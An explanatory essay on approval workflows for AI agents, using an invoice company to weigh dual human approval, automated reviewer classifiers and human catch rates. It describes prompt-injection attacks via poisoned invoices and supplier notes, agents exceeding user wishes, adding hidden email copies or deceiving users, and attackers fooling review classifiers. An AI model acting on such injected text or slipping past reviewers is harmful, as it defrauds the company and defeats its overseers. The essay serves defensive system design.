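Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) found more corrupt behaviour in a laboratory corruption game when two people had to decide together than when one person decided alone. The pairs could exchange messages, and their discussions tended to end in favour of profit. Approvers who answer separately, and who don't know in advance whom they will be paired with, have less opportunity to collude.

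*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. Sagan gives three reasons: a single cause can defeat all the guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. The same problems can arise at the invoice company. One convincing invoice can deceive both approvers, the manager can rely on the clerk, and the company may give the agent wider access because it believes two people check everything.

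### A workflow for the bank change

AWS lists multi-reviewer approval as one option for its highest-risk operations, alongside a single reviewer or a separate channel, and leaves the choice to each company's risk policy. It also warns that some built-in approval features assume the person using the application is the approver, so they can't provide a second one. AWS points companies that need separate reviewer roles to workflow software that pauses the job and routes the request.

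Suppose the clerk gives the agent a task in the morning, and an invoice later that day leads the agent to propose changing the paper supplier's account from the one ending 1234 to the one ending 9876. A sound procedure would run as follows.

1. The gateway holds the change and selects the approvers from a list that the agent can't edit. The clerk may be one of them, but the other must be someone who neither set the task nor administers the agent. Here it is the finance manager.
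2. The gateway sends both of them the same trusted display, and each signs that exact action on a separate phone. If either wants to correct a digit, the correction is a new action and both start again.
3. Neither can see the other's answer, or whether the other has answered, until both have decided.
4. Each checks different evidence. The clerk compares the new number with the supplier's signed letter or contract, and the manager telephones the supplier on a number from the company's own records. A number printed on the invoice would be no use, because whoever forged the invoice would answer the call.
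5. The request expires at five o'clock the next day. If either person hasn't answered, the gateway refuses the change. It may pass the request to a deputy before then, but the deputy must meet the same conditions as the manager.
6. The gateway makes the change only if both approve. One refusal ends the request, and the log records who answered, when, and on what evidence.

The procedure also needs a rule about repeated attempts. If two independent approvers together miss 16% of bad requests, an agent that can submit three different fraudulent changes has a 41% chance of getting at least one approved. OWASP recommends an alert for reversed refusals, and that alert should also cover approvals by a different pair, who may not know about the earlier refusal.

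AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its data sources and its likely consequences. This is a risk for dual approval, because both people would read the same account from an agent that may be hijacked. The company could show the reasoning to the clerk, who knows the task, but not to the manager.

If a dishonest clerk sets the agent a fraudulent task, the manager is the only check. This is the ordinary maker-and-checker arrangement, with the clerk as maker. The July IETF draft bans approval by the initiator. If that includes the person who set the task, the change would need two approvers besides the clerk, and a small finance department may not have three people. For a company of that size, the manager's telephone call is probably a better use of time than a third signature.

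A company can test whether its software enforces these rules. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating companies' agents, checks a finance agent's segregation of duties, approval thresholds and handling of exceptions. A simple test is to have one person try to give both approvals, including by using two accounts.

### Emergency override

Some actions are too urgent to wait for a second approver. An older version of the NIST control, quoted in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, waived dual authorization when public or environmental safety required an immediate response. The current version only instructs organizations to consider the risk in such cases, so a company has to write its own exception.

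At the invoice company, stopping a payment may be urgent, but changing a bank account almost never is. If the manager hears at 4:55 that criminals have taken over the paper supplier's account, the manager should be able to freeze payments to it immediately without a second approver, because a freeze is reversible. Entering the new account number can wait until the next day.

An engineer repairing a failed service at night may need to act alone. The override should work only for a named person using a separate credential, cover one action, expire within minutes, and alert a colleague immediately. Someone else should review it the next working day. Later review can't reverse an irreversible action, but it can discourage people from using the override for convenience and show the company which approvals are too slow. The review depends on a log that the same engineer can't erase. For that reason,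 NIST's catalogue also has a control, quoted in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act already sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

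The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include these.

The Act requires less independence than the workflow above. Its recitals, which explain the rules, allow the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggest that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. Such a log would show two confirmations, but not whether one person had simply followed the other. Hospital records of two signatures have the same limitation.

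### Whether another agent can be the second approver

OWASP accepts a second agent as the approver for some actions. Playbook 4 calls for "two-agent or human validation" of high-risk actions that involve authentication changes, so two agents could validate them without a person. Playbook 5 requires two agents to verify a change to an agent's own goals, and Playbook 6 recommends approval by several agents for decisions critical to a workflow.

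There is a good argument for pairing a person with a model. A model can compare every digit of an account number at any hour without tiring, and its mistakes probably differ from the clerk's. If the clerk misses 40% of bad requests, the model misses 30%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses 12%. Two people who each miss 40% independently would together miss 16%, and a pair in which the manager often follows the clerk would miss 28%.

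But the figures hold only for honest mistakes. If an attacker's text always misleads the model, the clerk and model together miss 40%, the same as the clerk alone. If two agents decide without a person and both read the same poisoned invoice, the company may have no working check. OWASP's list of threats includes one AI falsely vouching for another, and a fraudulent transaction that avoids manual review by collecting partial approvals from several agents.

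A model acting as the second approver is safer if it reads only the trusted display and the company's own records, not the invoice. Choosing a model from a different developer may also make shared errors less likely. For a change of bank details, the company should let the model refuse or raise a concern but not count its approval as one of the two required. That approval would not satisfy the NIST control, which requires two authorized individuals, or Article 14(5), which requires natural persons.

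For less serious actions, the company can measure how much the second agent adds. It could plant 100 bad requests over several months and count how many the clerk misses, how many the model misses, and how many both miss. If the clerk misses 40 and the model misses 30, about 12 would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated. A count of 25 would mean that the two tend to fail on the same requests. Some of the planted requests should contain text written to mislead a model, because a test of only honest errors would overstate the protection against an attacker.

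## The case for relying on limits and automated reviewers instead of prompts

If a model misses fewer of the planted bad requests than the clerk does, the company has a reason to stop asking the clerk about most actions. Some designers would stop asking even without the test. They argue that attention is the weakest part of an approval system, because each request uses some of it until it runs out. A bank's daily limit works as well on the 400th action as on the first, at any hour.

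### Limits that need no answer

The invoice company could set five limits that don't depend on anyone reading a request.

- A sandbox with no route to outside websites stops the upload if a poisoned invoice tells the agent to send the supplier list to a stranger.
- Narrow credentials open only what the job needs. If the agent's login can edit due dates but not bank details, a hijacked agent can't redirect the paper supplier's payments.
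- A spending cap at the bank stops payments above a set total, however many separate payments the agent makes.
- A protected branch is a main version of a program that nobody can change directly. If a coding agent maintains the company's payment software, it can propose a change that alters account numbers, but it can't put that change into use.
- Undo lets the clerk restore the 30 due dates if the agent gets them wrong.

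OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends sandboxes and short-lived credentials, as does OWASP's Playbook 3. The cheat sheet also advises blocking any network access the task doesn't need. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its own staff, in which its coding agent can reach expected sites, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can set requirements that users cannot override.

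A cap is most clearly useful during an attack. If a hijacked agent proposes a €50,000 payment to a stranger and the clerk reviewing it misses 40% of bad requests, the expected loss is €20,000. A cap of €6,000 a day limits the loss to €6,000 for each day that nobody notices the attack. However, the same cap would block the legitimate €8,400 payment to the paper supplier, so the clerk would have to make it directly through the bank.

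Undo can also replace many confirmation requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a command without being able to see what it would do. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. Public reports illustrate well how prompts fail, though they are a poor guide to how often such accidents happen.

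Their remedy, YoloFS, is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can go back to an earlier state. The user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. YoloFS still asks before an agent opens a sensitive file, because a leaked password can't be taken back. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

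Fixed limits have a different weakness, which is that many rules people care about are hard to express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code. Its automated estimate was that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a file or a command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect the content.

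### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer is a set of rules or a model that judges each tool call and lets it pass, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. It makes the decision the clerk would otherwise make, unlike a model that only sorts actions into tiers. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes most of its procedure.

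1. Fixed rules come first. If the user has written a rule to refuse an action or always ask about it, Anthropic applies that rule before any model sees the call.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review.
3. A model called the classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Its first answer is a bare yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
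4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.
5. If the classifier still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't argue for its action, and removes everything else the agent has read, so instructions in a poisoned document can't reach the classifier directly. A separate scan checks incoming material for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

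Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026.

| Test material | Error | First answer only | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed a harmful action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed a harmful action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

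The second look removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more harmful actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. At the invoice company, a clerk might write "sort out the paper supplier's record" and the classifier might take this as permission to change the bank account.

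Auto mode began as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Newer versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports that change with a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. It also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and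 may have used the two for different work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The reviewer's effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer on. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

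OpenAI's Auto-review feature judges only the actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found another way after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only three times, compared with 720 times under manual approval. In synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's wishes.

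Most reviewers read a command's text, which may not match what it does. The invoice company's agent might run a month-end script called "archive" that also deletes last year's ledger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file, each paired with a version in which the tool is harmless. The paper's reviewer, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with the network off and records its effects. A model then checks those effects against the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

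Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper and in at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score doesn't measure the version Anthropic sells. Caper would protect the company's ledger well, but it can't test a bank transfer and then undo it.

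### Asking only when the source is doubtful

A reviewer can also decide by tracing where the information behind an action came from. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels every piece of text an agent handles by how far its source can be trusted and how private it is. Before each step, a screener hides less trusted or more private texts that the step doesn't need. The resulting tool call takes on the labels of the texts the agent could see. Each tool has a policy on which labels it accepts, and RTBAS asks the user to confirm only when a call breaks that policy.

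Hiding text keeps one untrusted email from tainting everything that follows. It also limits the harm when a screener hides text by mistake, because the agent does its job less well but the hidden text can't influence the call.

RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. It completed up to 3% fewer tasks than an undefended agent during attacks, and 7% to 10% fewer without them. Those tests don't show how often RTBAS would interrupt a person, because it skipped suspicious calls instead of asking for confirmation. In a smaller test on private data, with 37 cases, the better version of RTBAS asked needlessly in 3, compared with 11 for a system that confirms every call. It also failed to ask in 4 cases where it should have.

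RTBAS suits an assistant that mostly acts on its user's words, but the invoice agent acts on documents from outsiders and takes every payment amount from them. RTBAS would therefore ask about all nine payments a day unless the company treated an invoice as trusted once it matched a purchase order. Similarly, in AgentDojo's office-chat tests, where many tasks depend on untrusted web pages, RTBAS completed at most a third of the tasks because it skipped the rest of the calls.

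As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no production system that screened requests by risk in this adaptive way, and none that labelled data by trust. The first finding was soon out of date, since Anthropic had described auto mode in March and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. Neither company has described a labelling system like that of RTBAS, so products have adopted risk screening but not that kind of labelling.

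The change also weakens Wang and colleagues' appeal to industry practice. Two of the 21 products they examined, Claude Code and Codex, now let a model make many of the decisions that used to go to a person. If industry practice counts as evidence, it has begun to support automated review as well.

### Fifteen models as approvers

An automated reviewer's decisions also depend on what it is shown. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models from nine companies the user's task, along with 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. They presented each request both as the agent described it and on a trusted display.

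| | Agent's description | Trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Range across the 15 models | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description but refused it when they saw the trusted display. Even a better model could not have detected the copy from the description, which didn't mention it.

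The 16% comes mostly from a flaw in the test material. To avoid real content, Kodathala and colleagues filled message bodies with placeholder text, which appeared in the display but not in the description. In 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, the stated reason was the placeholder. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. Even if every attack refused for a reason that mentioned a placeholder were counted as missed, the display would still have caught 92% of attacks.

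The experiment cost $8.48 for more than 6,000 decisions, or less than a fifth of a cent each, while three minutes of a clerk's time costs €2. The result also supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's explanations from its classifier. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the material the agent had read. But in the test of 15 models, showing an explanation in a box marked untrusted beside the exact call did no measurable harm.

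The 98% probably overstates what the invoice company would get. Every harmful request in the test departed from a specific task, so a model could compare the request with the task. The clerk's instruction to pay the invoices due today names no supplier or amount, so the company would have to give the model its purchase orders and supplier records for a similar comparison.

### What limits and reviewers miss

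A payment of €2,800 to the wrong Müller stays inside the sandbox, uses a valid credential and falls below the cap, so none of these limits stops it. Auto mode's classifier might miss it too. Anthropic acknowledges that because the classifier can't see what the agent has read, it can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up an item the user never named. The same would apply to an account number.

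Models do better when the permission is written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers can tell an authorised action from the same action without authority, such as a refund before and after the company withdraws an employee's power to grant it. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly. One of the others, a filter designed for offensive content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

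A second model doesn't necessarily help. On 1,215 access requests, the best reviewer was right 99.1% of the time and wrongly approved only one. Adding a second reviewer prevented that error but led to 171 more refusals of lawful requests. A company that counts only blocked actions could mistake this for better protection. Some models also look strict because they fail to return a usable answer, which stops the action without judging it. One small model failed this way on about three-quarters of cases when it had to fill in a structured form.

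Attackers can also mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers got Auto-review to approve commands it should have stopped, and warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. If misses were independent, an attacker with three tries would get at least one past the strengthened classifier about 20% of the time (1 − 0.93³). A cap enforced by a bank is useful behind such a reviewer because text that fools the reviewer can't raise the cap.

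The last objection is that somebody must answer for the decision. OWASP's cheat sheet calls for a named human owner for every change an AI tool writes, and it rejects AI approval as a substitute for human review. Defenders of automated review can reply that a person can be responsible for the limits without approving every action. The finance manager could sign off on the €6,000 cap and the list of permitted suppliers, and answer for any loss within them. This is reasonable for small or reversible losses. But after a change of bank details, the company may have to show a supplier or a court who agreed to it, and a classifier's approval wouldn't show that.

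### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that routine actions shouldn't need a person's review. OpenAI says that, for its own staff, low-risk everyday actions should run without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Wang and colleagues, who defend human approval, accept that a model can filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous cases. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers say auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of those changes.

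The disagreement is about the actions in between, and the expected-loss rule gives a rough idea of how many there are. Suppose an automated reviewer checks each call before the clerk does and misses 17% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's did on real coding actions. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, then about 0.17 in a thousand are still wrong after the review. Asking the clerk as well is worth €2 only when the possible loss exceeds

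2 ÷ (0.00017 × 0.6) ≈ €19,600

With the reviewer, the clerk would no longer need to confirm the three payments a day above the previous threshold of €3,333, such as the €8,400 to the paper supplier, but would still need to confirm the €50,000 bank change. The 17% figure comes from software work and covers honest overreach, so the company would have to measure its own reviewer on invoices, including poisoned ones, before relying on the higher threshold.

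## Do people still judge the requests they approve?

The €19,600 threshold and most of the earlier calculations assume that the clerk catches 60% of the wrong payments that reach the screen. If clerks catch far fewer, each request costs the same but protects much less. Wang and colleagues write that users still engage meaningfully with permission systems, while critics of approval point out that people rarely refuse a request.

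### What a high approval rate can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

At least three explanations fit a high approval rate. Most requests may be fine, in which case a careful person would approve nearly all of them. People may have stopped reading the requests. Or they may read carefully, but the requests lack the information needed to judge them.

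We can't tell these apart from the approval rate. At four requests a day, the invoice company's clerk answers about 1,000 in a working year. Suppose 20 of them are bad.

| Clerk | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, and the screen shows enough | 20 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 97% |
| Reads everything, but half the bad requests look fine on screen | 10 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 97% |
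| Refuses 3% at random, without reading | About 1 of 20 | About 29 of 980 | 97% |

A clerk who reads a complete confirmation screen stops every bad request, while one who approves without reading stops almost none. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

### Approval in everyday use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So people are willing to say no when they can understand and change what the agent proposes. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is weak evidence about how they would treat a dangerous command.

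Many users have also chosen to be asked for approval less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

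Users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as modest. These users supervise the agent instead of approving each action. That is reasonable for code that a developer can restore, but interrupting the agent can't reverse a payment it has already sent.

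The 97% therefore describes only answers to the remaining prompts from people who still receive them. Those people may be unusually careful or just new.

In their study of file damage, Zhong and colleagues identified the user's review as a cause in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the agent was running without prompts, so in most of these cases nobody judged the action. At least six of the 80 also involved one of the 31 uninformative prompts. Zhong and colleagues say users turn prompts off because they can otherwise face hundreds in one session.

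Their two categories leave out the case central to this dispute, in which a user carelessly approves a clear prompt. Among the reports that made it clear whether the user noticed the harm immediately, 83% of users did. That figure is probably too high, because people who never notice damage don't usually report it.

### Tests with planted bad requests

Researchers can avoid these problems by planting requests that they know to be harmful and counting the refusals.

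In an Anthropic study, paid testers doing coding work stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of all permission prompts, so testers late in a session were only slightly more likely to stop a dangerous command than users are to stop any command.

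The result has limits. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and someone protecting a company's live database might look harder. Testers who saw 50 prompts before the dangerous one may also have been people who click faster, which would explain some of the decline even if nobody's attention changed. And Anthropic published the study to support making its automated reviewer the default. Even so, owners would have to be far more careful than the testers to raise 13.6% to 60%.

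Other experiments found much better judgement. In the study by Yan, the 34 people who reviewed every action approved 94.1% of those the task required and refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They spent 142 seconds on approvals in total, or about eight seconds per request, which is apparently long enough to judge one plain sentence about a familiar matter.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media to review an office agent's requests. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, six of them harmful, using one of four screens. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, as many products do.

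| Experiment | Approvers | Harmful requests among those shown | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, shell commands | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, everyday tasks, asked about everything | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
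| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

In both smaller experiments, people refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so they were exercising judgement. At least three differences between these experiments and Anthropic's could explain the gap in results. Yan's and Hossain's participants only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to finish coding work. A sentence such as "read recent bank transactions" is easier to understand than a shell command. And people who see a harmful request every second or third time have good reason to stay alert. At the invoice company, where one payment or bank change in a thousand is wrong, the clerk might see one bad request a year.

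Some approvals that count as failures in these experiments may also be sincere. Yan labels an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, regardless of what the participant thought of it. Participants' tasks didn't include phoning the airport to confirm a flight, yet 88.2% of those asked about every action approved the call. Only 20.6% approved a public post announcing that the user was away. People apparently approved extra help they liked and refused much of what could hurt them.

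*Are You Sure?* tested whether people notice deception while working with an agent that an attacker has compromised. Its 303 participants did realistic jobs, such as choosing between job applicants, without being told that the study was about security. Only 8.6% perceived the attack, although 75.3% had said they felt confident about perceiving AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Participants who already had a habit of checking things did better. Security warnings often raised people's trust in the agent, apparently because they took a warning as a sign of openness. The participants were relying on the agent's work, not answering approval requests, so 8.6% isn't a catch rate for approvals, but it does show that people have little suspicion of an agent's work when they aren't asked to approve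 an action.

The choice of catch rate matters a lot to the invoice company. Before the calculation included the automated reviewer, the company's threshold for asking about a payment was €3,333.

| Share of bad requests the clerk catches | Threshold for asking |
|---|---|
| 75.8% | About €2,600 |
| 60% | About €3,300 |
| 45% | About €4,400 |
| 13.6% | About €14,700 |
| 5% | €40,000 |

If the clerk's catch rate is 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, asking about the €8,400 payment saves only 0.001 × €8,400 × 0.136 = €1.14, less than the €2 cost of asking. Asking about the €50,000 bank change still saves €6.80, but the company would gain more by improving the clerk's review of that request. Raising the catch rate to 60% saves another €23.20 per bank change, enough to pay for about 35 minutes of the clerk's time, which is longer than a phone call to the supplier takes.

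A company that has a person review requests after an automated reviewer should measure how many of the automated reviewer's misses the person catches. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%.

### Whether scrutiny falls with repetition

Concern about repeated warnings long predates AI agents. Hossain and colleagues summarise the main findings, including that few users attended to or understood the permission screens phone apps displayed on installation, and that people habitually accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser security warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI-written code, cites still older research in which people watching for rare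 signals noticed fewer over time and responded less to an alarm after repeated false ones.

This history makes it plausible that people will become habituated to agents' approval requests, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Browser warnings mostly interrupted people who wanted to reach a website, whereas an approver at work has at least some duty to read the request. Akhawe and Felt's finding that a warning's design affects how people respond is also evidence against the view that people simply ignore warnings.

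The best long-run data on agents come from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in public software projects. A pull request is a proposed change that project members review before it enters the main program. The 400 people made 11,429 reviews over seven months.

- Comparing the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and demands for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.
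- Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.
- In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming lenient about everything.
- The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so the later ones were not obviously easier to approve.

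Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. This argument is weaker than their data, because a reviewer who has learned that an agent's code is usually sound has good reason to spend less time on it. Better code also leaves less to comment on, and all four agents they compared received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code improved.

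Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by about nine points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin, which would be surprising if only one product had improved. But all three could have improved together, and the comparison covers only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approvals rose steadily. It didn't find the decline in the language of reviewers' comments that habituation research might predict, so reviewers who approve more may still be thinking about the changes they comment on.

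Yu's reviewers approved only 42.4% of pull requests even in their last tenth of reviews. But project members review a pull request as a separate task, with the full change in front of them, while a permission prompt interrupts something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners watched agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. There is probably no single rate at which people catch bad requests, since the same clerk may read a change of bank details carefully at ten in the morning and approve the fortieth month-end payment without looking.

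### When the request leaves out what matters

A request can leave out an important fact about what the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary name. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and allowed the agent to send files, so a clerk could read every word of the request, see nothing wrong, and approve it.

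The study compared four approval screens, and participants approved fewer harmful requests when the screen showed more information. They approved 55.0% when they saw only a short description, 43.3% when the screen added the exact arguments, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth screen presented the same facts as one statement of what the action would do, linked to the steps that supported it, and participants approved 24.2%. This last improvement may be chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

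More than half of the mistaken approvals disappeared when people were shown enough information. Participants also took longer when there was more to read, with a median of 16.3 seconds on the simplest screen and 33.2 on the fourth, so they hadn't stopped reading. Yet they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests when every relevant fact was in front of them. Some of those cases required them to follow a file through several intermediate steps, and there the two fullest screens each led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30. The percentages are rough because each group had only 20 people, who were unpaid and judged invented cases.

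The 31 uninformative prompts in the file-damage study are examples of the same failure in real use. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a project's setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Some prompts displayed long generated commands that few people could interpret at a glance. If these users had approved fewer requests, they would have been refusing commands at random.

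### Whether people run out of decisions

Decision fatigue is a popular explanation for careless approval. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of prolonged decision-making builds up.

The evidence for decision fatigue has become weaker. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for the effect in the records of nurses who assess patients by telephone. The paper is a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. According to a blog post by Risely, the study covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses. The post also describes a 2016 project in which 23 laboratories tested the related idea that willpower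 runs out. Among 2,141 participants, the pooled effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15), which is consistent with no effect.

An earlier study, announced by Linköping University (2019), found that repeated decisions did affect doctors' choices. Gustav Tinghög, one of its researchers, also co-wrote the 2025 study that found no evidence of the effect. Researchers may still find the effect in particular jobs, but a designer shouldn't treat it as established.

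The nurses' result applies only partly to people approving agent actions. Each call brings a new patient and a conversation, while permission prompts look alike and nearly always deserve a yes. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), a study of 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline, tested whether they drifted towards sending callers to another health professional the same day, which is the cautious choice. For an approver, the easy choice is to let the action run, so drifting towards it when tired would make them less careful rather than more.

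The 2025 study mainly changes the choice of remedy. If approvers ran out of mental energy, the company could give the clerk breaks and schedule bank changes for the morning. If they have instead learned that the answer is almost always yes, breaks won't help, because the clerk will still remember that afterwards. Fewer needless requests and an occasional planted bad one would help, because both make refusals less unusual. "Approval fatigue" remains a useful name for the decline in scrutiny, as long as designers don't assume that tiredness causes it.

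### The simulated approver

In the fatigue simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway asked the user to confirm nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. They chose the fatigue rate themselves, call the figures a sensitivity result, and name a user study as the natural next step. The four-point difference between asking about everything and asking selectively is therefore not enough to base a policy on.

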